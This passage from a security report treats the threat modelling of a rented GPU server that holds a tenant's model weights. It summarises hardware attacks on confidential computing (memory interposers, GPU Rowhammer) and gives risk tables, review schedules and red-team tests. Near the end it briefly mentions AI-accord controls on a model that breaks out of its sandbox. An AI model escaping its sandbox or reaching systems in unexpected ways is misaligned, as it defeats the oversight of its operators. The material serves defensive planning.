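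Memory encryption should make an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, useless, but current server processors have two weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. An earlier Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the processor also can't check whether the data it reads is current. If an interposer discards a write, the processor accepts the old data as new.

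Three attacks have exploited these weaknesses:

| Attack | Public since | Cost of interposer | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000, including recording equipment | DDR5 | Attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
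| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | DDR5 | Control of Intel TDX virtual machines and forged reports; less effect on AMD |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. With one stolen Intel key, they could sign false reports for any machine. Tenant B could therefore take the key from another server without opening the one tenant A rents. In one demonstration, Chuang and colleagues ran GPU programs with no protection, yet passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

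Someone has to install the interposer by hand, and both TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software. Tenant B can meet both requirements because it owns the machine. DDRop is easier to hide than earlier DDR5 attacks because its interposer takes only minutes to install and doesn't slow the memory down. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers have released its design and code, and that a simple software patch can't fix the weakness.

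### Whose threat model counts

Intel says these attacks fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to stop. In *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks*, its response to Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap, Intel notes that it described this limit in 2021 and says it won't register the attacks as vulnerabilities. It does recommend an optional integrity mode on newer processors, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position a few weeks later in *TEE.fail* (2025), and both Intel and AMD repeated it after DDRop. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU itself.

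Chuang and colleagues note that server chips rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) blames this mismatch on exaggerated promises and misconceptions among the companies that use the technology. The attacker doesn't have to own the site, and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server.

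Intel has been consistent about this exclusion, and customers who read its documents closely could have known about it. But the exclusion removes much of the protection against the party tenant A fears. Confidential computing still helps against an intruder who breaks into the host over the network or an administrator who works remotely, but it can't be the main defence against an owner willing to open the case.

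The scores for a dishonest operator change accordingly. They assume that tenant A uses fully patched hardware and has dealt with the introduced risks:

| Threat | Score before | Likelihood now | Harm | Score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator attaches equipment to the memory or the links | 5 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| The operator reads prompts and answers | 20 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| The operator copies the weights from storage or host memory | 25 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
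| The operator installs an altered driver, firmware or serving program | 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The operator slows or stops the service | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Attached equipment becomes the top threat because the easier attacks are blocked and the parts are cheap. A DDRop interposer costs less than running the server for 13 hours at the earlier estimate of $16 an hour.

### What tenant A can still do

Data-oblivious tokenization could reduce the likelihood of tenant B reading prompts, from 3 to 2, and the score, from 12 to 8, but it does not protect against an interposer.

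For that, tenant A needs servers in a building that it or someone it trusts controls. It should then record which processors are there and release keys only to those, so that an attacker can't obtain them with a key stolen from another machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists or checks of a machine's location. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, and Intel says platform owners can use the processors' certificates to show which ones they control. None of these measures would help while tenant B owned the building, because the attacker would have physical access to the listed processors.

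Tenant A could move to a provider whose claims an outsider has examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that Amazon's own staff have no access to customers' data. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group published a review of the claims in 2023. Customers still have to trust Amazon, which runs both the hardware and the site, and the 2023 review can't cover later changes. The protection also has to cover the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that data travels to the card unencrypted if the GPU isn't using its own confidential mode.

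If no trustworthy site is available, the weights shouldn't go on tenant B's server. Tenant A could still rent the server to run an unmodified public model on text that isn't confidential, since the operator would have little to steal.

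## Repeating the exercise and testing the defences

Even with an honest operator, the ratings for the example server depend on four facts that can change: GPU 7 has HBM, only one tenant uses it at a time, something clears its memory at every handover, and nobody has shown bit flips on a GPU with HBM. If one of these stops being true, a rating becomes wrong, but the threat table looks the same.

In the first exercise, a team finds threats and picks defences. Repeating the exercise on a schedule also lets the team check whether the assumptions behind each defence still hold.

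### Recording assumptions

Analysts often make assumptions to keep threat modelling manageable. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions in 96 threat models of the same system and found that analysts made them for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis. An excluded threat has no row in the table, so nobody is likely to reconsider it when the assumption fails. Each important assumption therefore needs its own entry.

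An operator of A6000 workstation cards might have written this one in July 2025:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Error correction stops Rowhammer on our cards |
| Ratings that depend on it | Bit flips in GPU memory; takeover of the host |
| Evidence | NVIDIA's notice of 9 July 2025; the only published attack caused single flips |
| Weak point | Two or three flips in the same block |
| What would refute it | Anyone changing data on a card with error correction on |
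| Who watches for that, and where | A named engineer; NVIDIA's notices and new Rowhammer papers |
| Expiry | The next session, or refutation if that comes first |

The assumption and the evidence need separate rows because people easily remember a recommendation as a guarantee. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*, NVIDIA recommended error correction as a precaution. The first row of the entry contains a stronger claim.

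### How long a false assumption lasts

Lin and colleagues publicly refuted this assumption on 25 August 2026, when they published GPUThor. How long the operator went on believing it would have depended on when somebody next looked at the entry:

| Review | Next look at the entry | Days after refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, on 1 July | 1 July 2027 | 310 |
| Quarterly | 1 October 2026 | 37 |
| Triggered by the paper | Late August 2026 | A few |

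The yearly review on 1 July 2026 would have confirmed the entry on error correction 55 days before the paper invalidated it. A quarterly reviewer would have revisited the entry on 1 October, leaving 45 days to act before the attack code was due for release on 15 November. A yearly reviewer would have kept relying on error correction for 228 days after that release date, until the next review. NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August, so an operator who followed vendor notices could have started work four days before the paper appeared.

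No public source could have corrected the entry much earlier. Lin and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and the large cloud providers on 29 April, but NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep them private until 25 August. A careful reviewer could still have noticed in July that the assumption about error correction was getting weaker. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* had warned that error correction could miss several bit flips at once. The strongest attack published by then also caused almost 50 times as many flips as the first, which made double flips much more likely. That was reason enough to stop sharing the cards, or at least to check the entry monthly.

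If assumptions fail at random times, each one stays in force for half the review interval on average. The average number of false assumptions that an operator relies on at any moment is

N × λ × D,

where N is the number of assumptions, λ the share that fail each year and D the average delay, in years, before someone notices. Suppose an operator has 20 assumptions and a fifth of them fail each year. With yearly reviews, two are false at any given time. With quarterly reviews, the average is 0.5. If triggers catch three-quarters of the failures within five days and quarterly reviews catch the rest, it falls to about 0.17. Triggers alone wouldn't be enough, because the failures they missed would stay in the record indefinitely.

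### A quarterly session

Two hours is a reasonable length for a repeat exercise on a machine like the example server, if the participants receive the test results and an up-to-date inventory beforehand.

| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 20 | Compare the drawing with the inventory: cards, memory types, driver and firmware versions, sharing modes, tenants |
| 30 | Go through the assumptions; confirm, change or delete each one |
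| 20 | Discuss failed tests and tests that nobody ran |
| 30 | Look for new threats and re-rate the affected rows |
| 10 | Renew or withdraw the acceptance of each residual risk |
| 10 | Give every action a name and a date |

The session needs someone who runs the GPU hosts, someone who maintains the serving software, a security specialist who follows new attacks, and the person who accepts the residual risks. For the example server, both tenant A and the operator should send people, because neither knows the whole system.

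It helps to include people in different jobs because they notice different things. For *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues asked staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems, to name the one asset their work depended on most. Of 18 technicians, 16 named a technical tool such as a firewall, while four of six support staff named something like relationships, funding or policies. It also helps to invite one person who hasn't seen the threat table to list threats from the drawing before reading it.

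The record should contain the date, the people present, the version of the drawing, every changed score with its reason, and any disagreement. Old versions are worth keeping because the team needs to know, for example, which test justified lowering a score from 12 to 4 two years ago.

### Events that call for an extra session

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New card model or memory type | Known bit flips, error correction, encryption of main memory |
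| New sharing mode | Timing leaks, clearing of memory, accepted risks that depended on the old mode |
| New driver, firmware or hypervisor | Settings that the update may have reset; all acceptance tests |
| Vendor notice | Whether the inventory contains the affected product and version |
| Published attack | Which assumption it breaks, and on what hardware |
| Failed test, alarm or break-in | Whether the same weakness exists on other servers |
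| New owner or subcontractor at the hosting company | Who now controls the host, the building and the management network |

Most of these events don't need a full meeting. NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on 30 September 2026 alone, and holding a session for each would take up nearly all of an operator's time. The engineer who watches for notices can decide within a working day whether an event affects any assumption. If it doesn't, the normal update and a rerun of the tests are enough. Otherwise, the engineer calls in the people responsible for the affected rows.

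This depends on a good inventory. In its advisory on GPUThor, OSG told sites to list their GPU models and memory types first. An operator who has to log in to every server to find out which cards have GDDR6 could lose the days that a trigger is supposed to save.

Tenant A can't see most of the operator's changes, so its contract should require the operator to announce any new sharing mode, card or subcontractor in advance and to report emergency changes within a day.

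### The second round for the example server

Suppose the team made its threat table on 1 July 2026 and meets again on 1 October. Between the two meetings, the operator has installed updates weekly and moved tenant B into a virtual machine with GPU 7 passed through to it. Tenant A has given each of its customers a separate prompt cache.

| Threat | July | October | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant B reads what tenant A left on GPU 7 | 12 | 12 | The host's driver no longer clears the card |
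| Tenant B takes over the host through the GPU driver or Linux kernel | 20 | 10 | Virtual machine, faster updates, nested virtualization off |
| A careless setting lets tenant B out | 15 | 10 | Virtual machine, automatic checks at each start |
| An outsider gets into the management controller | 10 | 10 | Work on isolating the network is overdue |
| Tenant B reads host memory through a processor flaw | Not listed | 10 | New row, after the attacks published in August and September |
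| Tenant B flips bits in GPU 7's page tables | 5 | 5 | The card has HBM; the rating no longer counts on error correction |
| Tenant B slows or crashes tenant A's service | 8 | 4 | The virtual machine has a fixed share of processor cores and memory |
| One of tenant A's users learns another's prompt | 9 | 3 | Separate caches passed the timing test |
| Tenant B works out when tenant A is busy | 3 | 3 | The acceptance from July is still valid |

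The highest score belongs to leftover data on GPU 7, a threat the team thought it had dealt with. The card passed the test for leftover data in July, and the threat's score fell to 4. That result depended on the host's driver clearing the card. The switch to passthrough in September made the host safer but stopped the driver from doing this. The team sets the score back to 12 and stops renting out GPU 7 that evening. The operator then has a trusted virtual machine clear the card between tenants. The card passes the test again two days later, and the score returns to 4.

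The management controller has moved up the list even though nothing about it has changed. In July it ranked fourth, and the engineer responsible for it spent the summer on the more urgent problems above it. It now shares the highest remaining score. The team gives the task to someone with time to do it and sets a two-week deadline.

To address the new row on processor flaws, tenant A changes its software to fetch the key to its stored weights only when it loads the model, then erase the key from host memory. An attacker could still read users' text but would rarely find the key, so the harm falls from 5 to 4 and the score from 10 to 8.

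The team had already discussed GPUThor in an extra session in August. All eight GPUs have HBM, so the team could keep using them. But the inventory also has to cover the spare server that handles tenant A's traffic during updates. If that server has A6000s, the operator must not let other tenants run code on it. The Next Web relays a report that GPUThor's way of taking over a host could still work on the A100, which also has HBM and similar error correction. The attacker would first need bit flips on that card, which nobody has produced. The team will therefore drop its assumption about HBM when the first flip is published, without waiting for a complete attack.

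The operator holds two more short sessions in response to events in November, and neither session changes a score. The KVM escape on AMD processors requires nested virtualization, which is already off, so the operator only has to install the fix. For the timing leak between separate GPUs, the operator checks that the memory of tenant B's virtual machine is attached to the same processor as GPU 7.

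### Turning threats into tests

A defence needs a test that someone else can repeat and a pass mark chosen in advance. Without one, an engineer can find reasons to accept almost any result. The thresholds below are examples.

| Threat | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover data on GPU 7 | Search for a random marker after a handover | No copies in 300 handovers |
| Takeover of the host | Compare installed versions with published fixes | Urgent fixes within two days, others within seven |
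| Careless setting | Start a machine as a customer would and list what it can reach | One GPU, no host folders, no unexpected devices |
| Management controller | Try to connect from the internet and from a tenant's machine | No reply on any port |
| Processor flaws | Read the Linux status files; search the server's memory for a test key | No file reports "Vulnerable"; key absent after loading |
| Bit flips | Check the card model, error correction and IOMMU; send the monitoring system a false error count | Settings as recorded; alarm within ten minutes |
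| Slow service | Use tenant B's full share of the host | Tenant A's median wait for a first token rises by less than 10% |
| Prompt leaks | Time matching prompts from two accounts | No difference, although the same test on one account finds one |
| Timing leaks | Check the conditions under which someone accepted the risk | GPU 7 undivided; tenant A's weights only on its own GPUs |

To test the defences against bit flips, the operator checks the settings and the alarm but doesn't hammer the memory, because hammering could use up a card's spare rows.

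The 300 handovers come from a simple calculation. If each handover leaves data behind with probability p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a run 5 per cent of the time is roughly

p = 3 / n.

After 20 clean handovers, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven, but after 300 it is probably below one in 100. GPU 7 changes tenants once each evening, so 300 real handovers would take ten months, and every driver update would restart the count. The operator can instead simulate 300 handovers on an identical card in a test machine, which would take ten hours at two minutes each.

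Testers also need to check from time to time that each test can fail, because a broken test can keep reporting success for years. They do this by switching the defence off on an empty machine and confirming that the test fails.

### Red teams and document reviews

In a document review, someone compares the drawing, settings and policies with what the organisation says it does. This takes little effort and covers the whole system, but it leaves the assumptions behind the policies untested. On 26 August 2026, an operator of A6000s with error correction and the IOMMU switched on would have passed a review based on NVIDIA's 2025 advice, though Lin and colleagues had just gained root on such a machine. A review can also miss a setting that is recorded as on but has no effect. OSG told administrators to verify that the IOMMU was both enabled and actively restricting the GPU's access to memory.

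A red team attacks the real system with permission. For the example server, the team could rent GPU 7 for two weeks as an ordinary customer and try to read a random string that tenant A had placed in its own container. It could also try to read a second string placed in a dummy prompt. Using planted strings lets the team prove that it can read another user's text without exposing any real user's data.

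The operator should record how far the team got and when monitoring first detected them. The detection time may be the more useful result. Neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected the L1TF Reloaded attack on their clouds.

An unsuccessful attack by a red team is weaker evidence that the defences work than it seems. Three people working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. RAND's OC3 attackers, the group that tenant A plans against, are ten professionals with several months. In three months they would put in about 130 person-weeks, more than 20 times as much. A head start, such as root access inside tenant B's virtual machine or an account on the management network, can narrow the gap by letting the red team spend its time on the next boundary instead of looking for a way through the first.

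Red teams also need limits. The operator should warn tenant A, forbid techniques that could damage the cards, and agree with the red team on a way to stop the exercise. A tenant who wants to attack the operator's host needs written permission first.

### Evidence that threat modelling works

The best field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, where Stevens and colleagues taught a threat-modelling method to 25 of the 67 employees in 2017. Each participant attended a one-hour class, then applied the method to their own job in an individual session averaging 37 minutes. They proposed 147 measures in total. By their own account, about a third were new, a third improved on existing defences and the rest were already in place.

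The researchers looked at three of the resulting changes after 120 days:

- Two-step login on 80 accounts had stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts.
- Sensors on 1,331 previously unmonitored machines had detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside researchers had found three unknown flaws in a public web server.

The study had no comparison group, and the employees had volunteered. The measures were ordinary, and new sensors on unmonitored machines would probably have detected attacks whatever the reason for installing them. But Cyber Command already followed official security standards, and those hadn't led it to take these steps. The study also supports frequent reviews. Before the training, employees who knew the existing assessments said they weren't done often enough, and one remarked that "compliance is only as good as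 your last assessment". A month after the training, seven employees were using the method to assess risks continually.

STRIDE has a much weaker record on completeness. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years as they analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, the average team found 21 valid threats, missed 39 and listed 5 that were wrong. Over the whole study, teams missed 64 to 69 per cent of the threats, and 19 to 24 per cent of those they listed were wrong. They missed denial-of-service threats most often. Teams that spent longer didn't find more, and the students had little idea how much they had overlooked.

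Experienced engineers may do better than students, but the comparison used STRIDE's own catalogue of threats, so a threat outside the catalogue didn't count as missed. It isn't safe to assume that the first table for a GPU server is complete.

The order of work may matter too. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who assessed it at the end. But the two groups found these threats at a similar rate, and the second group finished early, so part of the difference may come from the first group's extra time.

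None of these studies involved a GPU server. No published study has measured whether threat modelling reduces leaks or break-ins on GPU infrastructure, or whether quarterly sessions work better than yearly ones. The case for frequent reviews there rests on calculations of delay and on examples like GPUThor.

### Using AI to find threats

Language models can read a drawing and list threats in minutes, which would make the exercise much quicker to repeat. Tests of how complete these lists are have given mixed results. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested tools on two applications whose developers had deliberately filled them with flaws. The threats listed by their own tool, which ran on GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, compared with 39 for Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. Microsoft's tool missed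 all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature.

The researchers evaluated their own product and didn't count irrelevant threats, so a tool that produced a very long list could have scored well. The result for the larger application also combined two configurations, one of which missed 9 of the 63 flaws and the other 11. If those misses had been unrelated, the two would have had only one or two in common, but they had five. Running a similar tool again therefore helps less than it would if the misses were unrelated, and the same probably applies to asking the same people every quarter.

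Other studies are less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts. The tools were especially poor at finding the threats that experts found. The wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the underlying model's ability to reason. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable.

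It is also unclear how much these tools help people at work. *Auspex* (2025) points out that none of the earlier studies it reviewed showed whether practising threat modellers found the tools valuable. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a pilot with 41 students and a planned study of professionals.

Models have improved since these tests, so operators should test a current model on the kind of system they run. Adamov and colleagues' method would work here. One engineer sets up a test server with 20 deliberate weaknesses, such as a missing clearing step, a shared MPS socket and an IOMMU in identity mode. The tool and the usual team are then given the drawing and list threats separately. Operators can then bring in an outside specialist for the kinds of weakness that both miss.

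### Rules and promises on reviews and audits

Most official guidance lets organisations decide how often to repeat the exercise. NIST's catalogue of security controls requires organisations that adopt it to review their risk assessments at an interval they choose, and to update them after significant changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead requires signatories that develop the most capable models to reassess their safety and security framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate.

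Some developers have made their own commitments. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for plans to revise the threat model for stolen weights over time. It also called for independent checks of that threat model and periodic tests by expert red teams, but set no fixed interval for them.

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to dates for carrying out the voluntary accord they signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the following:

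| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

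These commitments concern the behaviour of models more than the security of the machines that run them. The controls on unexpected access could still lead to better monitoring of GPU hosts, since a model that breaks out of its sandbox does so on one of those machines. But an auditor could approve a company's model tests without checking whether its GPUs clear their memory between customers.

The operator of the example server isn't among the six companies, so tenant A has to get similar assurances by contract. It can ask for the quarterly test results, the right to send its own red team once a year and a copy of any outside audit. It should also check the audit's scope, because a report on the operator's offices and staff accounts could leave out the GPU hosts.
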